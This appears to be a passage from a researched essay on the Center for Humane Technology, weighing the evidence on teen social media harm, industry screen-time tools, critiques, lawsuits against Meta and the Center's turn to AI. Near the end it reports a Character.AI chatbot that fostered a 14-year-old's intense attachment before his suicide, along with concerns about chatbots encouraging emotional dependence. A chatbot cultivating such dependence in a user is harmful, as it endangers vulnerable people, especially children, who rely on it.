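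Twenge (2017) explains in *Sources, Methods, and Separating Cohorts and Time Periods*, an appendix to *iGen*, that she chose relative risk because readers find correlations hard to interpret. That's a fair reason, but a headline that gives only the relative risk makes the groups sound much more different than they are. The small share of variation can also mislead. If heavy use caused the whole gap in the example, it would make 10 of the 1,000 teenagers unhappy, or 100,000 in a population of 10 million.

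The example doesn't show whether social media made the teenagers unhappy. The numbers would be the same if social media had no effect on mood but unhappy teenagers went online more. In that case, 30 of the 110 unhappy teenagers (27 per cent) would become heavy users, as would 170 of the 890 others (19 per cent). A third factor could also produce these numbers.

Twenge acknowledged this problem in *The Atlantic* and responded by citing a study in which researchers texted college students five times a day for two weeks. The study found that Facebook use came before lower mood, but lower mood didn't lead to more Facebook use. That result might not hold for eighth-graders, and Twenge's own surveys questioned different pupils each year, so she couldn't use them to check the order of events.

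Her better argument was that depressive symptoms rose just as smartphones became common. The share of pupils with high depressive symptoms went from 16 per cent in 2010 to 21 per cent in 2015, with almost all of the increase among girls. Unemployment and the stock market did not follow the same pattern. This makes phones a plausible cause, but a few yearly averages can't rule out other changes in those years.

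Other researchers raised objections before the campaign had made much use of the figures. In Scientific American's *Social Notworking*, the psychologist Holly Shakya noted that depressed people might simply spend more time on social media, and the mental health researcher Kelly Aschbrenner noted that the surveys didn't ask what teenagers were doing there. Later, *New-Media Screen Time Is Not (Necessarily) Linked to Depression*, a commentary in the same journal, called the paper's correlations negligible and pointed out that they disappeared among boys.

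### The dispute over 0.4 per cent

In 2019 the Oxford researchers Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reanalysed both of Twenge's surveys together with a British one. They worried that a researcher could find almost any result in such large surveys, because there are many ways to define well-being, many kinds of technology to include and many other factors to adjust for. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019), there were more than 600 million possible combinations of these choices. Orben and Przybylski ran a large sample of them and looked at the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis.

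In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. In the same data, eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. The association with being bullied was 4.3 times as strong as the one with technology use. They concluded that the effects were "too small to warrant policy change".

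The comparison with potatoes is a useful warning. Hardly anyone believes that potatoes make teenagers miserable, so an association of this size can easily arise without any harm behind it. But the comparison doesn't show that screens are harmless, and the 0.4 per cent is compatible with Twenge's percentages, as the example of the 1,000 teenagers illustrates. The statistics alone don't support the conclusion about policy, because whether a small harm justifies a rule also depends on how many people it affects and what downsides the rule would have.

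Twenge replied to the Oxford result in 2020 with *Underestimating digital media harm*, written with Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and two others. She and Haidt have long argued that averages across all screens and both sexes hide the group at most risk, girls who spend many hours on social media. Twenge's 2017 paper offers them some support. After adjusting for background and time with friends, the correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms was 0.08 for girls and 0.04 for boys. Even among girls, social media use accounted for well under 1 per cent of the variation in symptoms. The differences at the extremes were larger. Among pupils who used devices for five or more hours a day, 48 per cent had a suicide-related outcome, against 29 per cent of those who used them for one hour.

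The argument resumed in 2024, when Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames phones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. In a review for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argued that where studies found a link over time, it suggested that teenagers who already had problems used social media more, or differently. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, presents his opposing view that social pressure and addictive design pull some teenagers, especially girls, into heavy use, which then raises their risk of depression and anxiety. Both could be true, since a girl who goes on Instagram because she is unhappy may come away feeling worse.

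### Experiments and verdicts

Experiments are the obvious way to establish what causes what. Michigan Public (2023) reported in April that three different types of experiment all indicated harm. The economist Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, which slightly improved their well-being. In 2025, Allcott and a larger team published a similar experiment, conducted around the 2020 election with tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. The improvements were again small, about 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

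These results make it harder to say that the whole association exists because unhappy people use social media more. But the participants were students and other adults, while the 2018 campaign was about children. In late 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The evidence for some harm is stronger than it was when the Center launched, but the likely average effect is still much smaller than the campaign implied with its percentages, although the average may hide serious harm to a minority.

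Juries have been less cautious. New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and the trial began on 9 February 2026. Raskin testified, according to *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* (Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan). The jury found against Meta on 24 March. Fortune (2026) called it the first verdict in that year's series of trials over children's safety on social media.

The jurors decided Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience. They counted thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million. Tribune Chronicle's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that this was less than a fifth of what the state asked for, and that Meta's shares rose after the verdict. In The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety*,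 a Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and would appeal.

The verdict supports the Center's complaint that companies mislead families about their products. It is weaker evidence about addiction or the average effect on children, because the state sued under a consumer protection law and much of Meta's defence was about harmful content and "bad actors" on its platforms.

A second case dealt with addiction more directly. The plaintiff, known as KGM, had become addicted and depressed. The companies blamed her parents, and blamed her for opening accounts before she was 13. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, reports that the jury "did not respond well" to this. The companies also argued that no scientific evidence shows their platforms harming adolescents' mental health, and Zuckerberg has repeatedly called the research merely correlational.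 Many more juries will have to judge that argument, because thousands of similar cases are on the way.

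## Did the relaunch change the industry, or lend it a slogan?

Facebook took up the campaign's slogan before the Center had launched. At the start of January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg set himself the goal of making sure "the time we all spend on Facebook is time well spent", as quoted in Quartz's *Technology's “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning*. On 11 January he announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family and show less from publishers and brands. The cut did not apply to ads, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook in the short term, but thought the business would gain in the long run.

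Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) reported in its annual results that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. Facebook made these changes in 2017, and WGBH (2018) noted that the usage data did not reflect the January announcement.

Facebook's changes cut use by an estimated 50 million hours a day, about 5 per cent of a total of roughly a billion. With 1.4 billion daily users, the reduction came to about two minutes each, out of some 43. Total hours could still have grown since the previous year, because the estimate covered only the effect of the changes and Facebook had 14 per cent more daily users than a year earlier.

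The Center launched on 4 February, too late to have caused any of this. Harris's earlier campaign may have, since the phrase was his and he had spent 2017 presenting his complaint to large audiences.

Whether Facebook stopped treating time spent as a goal is disputed. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, Zuckerberg said that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until some time in 2017, when the company turned to other metrics (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*). But at a trial in Los Angeles a few weeks earlier, the plaintiff's lawyer had shown jurors internal "milestones" for Instagram. These projected that daily use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Zuckerberg called time a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. A projection isn't quite a target, and any company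 that sells advertising will forecast usage, but Meta was clearly still measuring time spent.

In Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay (formerly the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood), criticized executives for stopping Instagram from removing visible like counts and plastic surgery filters, features he considers inherently addictive.

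### The screen-time tools of 2018

Google was the first to announce tools for limiting use, at its developer conference in May 2018. *100 things we announced at I/O ‘18* (2018) describes a dashboard for the next version of Android that would show users how long they had spent in each app, how often they had unlocked their phone and how many notifications they had received. An app timer would nudge them as they approached a limit they had set. Wind Down, a bedtime mode, would fade the screen to grey, as the Center also advised. YouTube users could ask for reminders to take a break, or have the day's notifications arrive in a single batch, which comes closest to what Harris called for in his slot-machine argument.

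Apple followed on 4 June with Screen Time. Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) describes its weekly reports, time limits for individual apps and scheduled "downtime". Parents could set all this remotely for their children, who could ask for more time when a limit ran out.

On 1 August, Facebook and Instagram announced a dashboard, a daily reminder and a way to mute notifications temporarily. *New Tools to Manage Your Time on Facebook and Instagram* (Ranadive and Ginsberg, 2018) explains that users could find the tools on the settings page and change or cancel the reminder at any time. The reminder didn't close the app. Instagram had already added a "You're All Caught Up" message to the feed, which was more interesting because it gave people a natural place to stop.

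Google, Apple and Facebook had all announced new tools within six months of the Center's launch, though Apple's would not reach most users until the autumn. The Center's influence is hard to judge from this timing, because the companies were already under pressure. In January 2018 two large Apple shareholders, the investment firm Jana Partners and California's teachers' pension fund, had publicly asked Apple for better parental controls, and Apple had replied that more were coming. Google had also acted before the Center's launch. By June its Family Link app had offered parents controls like Apple's new ones for nearly a year, as Consumer Reports pointed out. Apple had introduced its first parental controls for the iPhone in 2008.

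None of the companies named the Center in these announcements. Ranadive and Ginsberg credited mental health experts, academics, Facebook's own research and feedback from users. This is weak evidence against the Center's influence, because a company may prefer not to thank a critic who has embarrassed it. Most likely, Harris and his allies helped create pressure on every large company to announce something about digital well-being, and the relaunch added publicity to a movement already under way.

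### Did people use their phones less?

A year later, Google's *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* reported that app timers helped people stick to their goals more than 90 per cent of the time, and that Wind Down users had cut their nightly use by 27 per cent on average. It did not compare these users with similar people who lacked the tools. Someone who switches on a bedtime mode probably wants to put the phone down anyway, and a generous time limit is easy to keep.

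Independent research is less favorable to the dashboards. Shortly after they appeared, Laura Zimmermann had students at IE University in Spain (242, according to the study's abstract) turn on screen-time tracking and send in screenshots of the results. The students became better at estimating their own use, and many enjoyed the tracking, but Zimmermann reports no reduction in their overall screen time in *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy*. Few of them tried the features that restrict use. In a second study, people preferred tracking to blocking even though they rated tracking as less effective.

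Tools that make a phone less pleasant or harder to use do better. In *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (2023), Zimmermann and Sobolev compared greyscale, self-imposed time limits and simple tracking among 112 people. Greyscale immediately cut screen time, by around 18 per cent according to Zimmermann, and cut it more than either alternative.

The best evidence on time limits comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, summarised in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an app that could block Facebook, Instagram and other services once users reached a daily limit they had set. Limits were optional, but 89 per cent of the group set one, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits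 for another three weeks.

The researchers' app was stricter than the companies' tools, though. Some participants could override a limit at once, but others had to wait up to 20 minutes and some couldn't extend it at all. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, which made them more likely to set them. Apple's and Google's tools mostly let users override a limit immediately, and Allcott and colleagues write that people rarely use the built-in tools, partly because companies bury them in menus. Apple's version may still help those who turn it on. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) cites research by Hoong which found that Apple's app limits can reduce time in the apps people choose to restrict. But the wider literature is weak, and a review of 19 studies, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Apps Designed to Reduce Mobile Phone Use*,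 rated only one as methodologically strong.

The State of Tennessee alleges in its lawsuit against Meta that staff knew by March 2020 that the time figures in Facebook and Instagram's tools were wrong. It quotes one employee who wrote, "We're sharing bad metrics externally". By the middle of that year, an Instagram team had recommended removing the tools. Instagram's head of policy objected that the time dashboard and the end-of-feed message were the company's "biggest proof point" on addiction. Another employee, who had wanted to remove the tools, accepted that the regulatory and brand risk of removing them outweighed the benefit to "the few users who use it".

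A plaintiff selected these quotations from a much larger set of documents, and Meta told CBS News that a related complaint by a group of states relied on "cherry-picked documents". Even so, the quotations are specific and damaging, and they suggest that at least some staff valued the tools more for Meta's reputation than for their benefit to users.

### Tarnoff and Weigel's critique

The writers Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel had predicted something like this in *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*, an essay published in the *Guardian* on 3 May 2018, before Facebook announced its tools. They used the name "tech humanism" for the view that better design can realign technology with human nature, and called the Center its hub. They agreed that Harris and his colleagues meant well and were right about manipulative design, but disputed their diagnosis.

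Tarnoff and Weigel argued that manipulative design is a symptom, and that the underlying problem is that a few corporations own the digital services people depend on and run them for profit. People who treat the problem as one of health or design look to individuals to change their habits or to designers to change their products, and don't ask who should control the services. Tarnoff and Weigel added that Silicon Valley had been "humanising" computers since the 1960s and had grown rich by doing so. Steve Jobs put friendly machines into millions of homes and pockets, and so helped create the situation that the Center was complaining about.

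Tarnoff and Weigel next asked who gets to decide what is humane. They denied that there is a fixed human nature for technology to align with, because people have always changed along with their tools. In their view, anyone who claims to know what human nature is gains authority over everyone else. They quoted Harris as saying, "We have a moral responsibility to steer people's thoughts ethically." The language of public health also gives experts authority, because people consult a doctor about a disease rather than vote on it. It can also lead people to treat harmless behaviour as an illness. Their example was an autistic boy who stares at a screen because it helps him tolerate being in a crowd.

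Finally, Facebook could give up some viral videos and earn more from the time users still spent on the site. The company uses messages, likes and profile visits to calculate a score called "coefficient", which estimates how close two users are. The score helps it choose what to show people and which advertisements to aim at their friends. An hour of chatting with friends provides much better data for the score than an hour of viral videos. Tarnoff and Weigel compared this to the factory owners of nineteenth-century England, who could not lengthen the working day any further and so found ways to get more out of each hour.

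Their remedies were antitrust law, taxes, stricter rules on data, and publicly or cooperatively owned alternatives to the big platforms, modeled on municipal broadband in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

### How well does the critique hold up?

The essay is least fair about the Center's politics. Tarnoff and Weigel wrote that the Center's proposals "remain confined to the personal level", but the Center had wanted governments to put pressure on the companies from the start, and its launch campaign supported legislation within weeks. The critics could fairly say that the Center wanted rules for Facebook but did not address ownership. They wanted to break up the power of such companies and put some of the infrastructure in public hands. The Center's tiny lobbying budget also lends some support to their criticism.

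The evidence on paternalism is mixed. In the survey that accompanied Allcott and colleagues' experiment, about 40 per cent of participants wanted to reduce their phone use by more than a fifth, without needing Harris to persuade them. But about 42 per cent wanted no change, and most thought their phones made their lives better. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, so the figures for the general population may differ. Allcott and colleagues concluded that tools people choose for themselves may suit the problem better than uniform restrictions, which gives the critics some support.

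The best support for the argument about profit comes from Facebook's own statements. Fortune (2018) reported that Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg assured investors on the day of the results that the business would be fine. Zuckerberg argued that "when you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it", according to TheWrap's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Says More Changes Are Coming to News Feed*. Advertising revenue for the quarter was 48 per cent higher than a year before.

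But that growth doesn't show that the theory is correct. Facebook was already growing very fast, and a cut of two minutes per user would hardly have been visible in its accounts. Tarnoff and Weigel showed that Facebook could afford the change and expected to benefit from it, but not that conversations with friends earned it more per hour than videos had.

Later events suggest that Facebook did not permanently switch from seeking more hours of use to seeking richer ones. Meta launched Reels, its feed of short videos, in 2020, and Allcott and colleagues describe a general shift on social media from friends' posts to creators' content picked by algorithms. This is close to the opposite of what Zuckerberg promised in January 2018. He seems to have kept to "time well spent" for as long as it suited the business, which supports the critics' suspicion of him more than their theory of how he would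 make money.

Weigel and Tarnoff repeated their case on an episode of the podcast Team Human titled *Humane Tech Or Capitalism Rebranded?* In August 2018, after Facebook announced its tools, Quartz reached the same verdict on the slogan, writing that a social movement had "become a marketing strategy". It noted that even Comcast, which had donated airtime to Truth About Tech, was now promoting a "Phone Cleanse".

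Harris largely agreed about the tools. On the day of Facebook's announcement, he spoke at a San Francisco conference on decentralising the internet and did not mention the announcement. According to Quartz, he saw the advertising business itself as the disease. He warned the audience that if they decentralised existing systems without facing the harms, they would spread those harms and lose the ability to track them. This partly answers Tarnoff and Weigel. On this account, Harris accepted that design is a symptom, and his position implies that a Facebook that cooperated but still sold advertisements might be just as bad.

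### From "human downgrading" to artificial intelligence

In April 2019 the Center presented a new agenda to an invited audience from the technology industry in San Francisco. Andrew Marantz described the gathering in a *New Yorker* article on Silicon Valley's "crisis of conscience", which Longreads (2019) excerpted. Harris introduced the term "human downgrading". He argued that addiction, distraction, isolation, polarisation and misinformation are parts of one system, in which companies weaken people's abilities to capture their attention. The harms worsen each other, for example when a lonely person spends longer online or a distracted one is easier to mislead.

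The agenda moved the Center away from screen time, which companies had easily turned into a feature. A dashboard that counts minutes does nothing about polarisation. The agenda also put the blame more firmly on the competition for attention as a whole. But "downgrading" still implies that people have declined from some standard, the assumption Tarnoff and Weigel had attacked. Harris was also still addressing the industry's executives and designers.

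The Center then extended the argument to artificial intelligence. In March 2023 Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", in which they described social media feed algorithms as humanity's first contact with AI, and systems that generate text and images as the second. They argued that society lost the first encounter because companies raced for engagement. Now companies were racing to release powerful models, they said, and any firm that slowed down for safety would lose ground to the others. Like Harris's story about his start-up Apture, this account does not assume that anyone has bad intentions.

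The analogy is good on competition and weaker on advertising. Many AI companies charge subscriptions, the remedy Harris proposed for Facebook in 2016. If their products still harm people, removing advertisements is not enough to prevent harm. The Center answers that chatbot makers also compete for users' trust and emotional attachment, which are valuable however a company makes its money.

The Center has since helped take that argument to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of them and killed himself. The Center gave her lawyers expert advice. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several similar ones.

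Lawsuits like these make the critique of design less tame than Tarnoff and Weigel expected. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million, as Allcott and colleagues note. The sum is trivial for either company, but later cases could multiply it. In much of its policy work on AI, the Center likewise wants the law to treat AI systems as products, so that a company is liable when a careless design hurts someone.

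Common Sense has both criticized AI companies and worked with them. It publishes risk ratings of their products, and in 2025 it advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It has also worked with OpenAI since January 2024 on guidelines and teaching materials for families. In late 2025, Common Sense and OpenAI proposed rival California ballot measures on children and AI. In January 2026, they merged the measures into a joint proposal that included age checks, independent safety audits and limits on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence in children.
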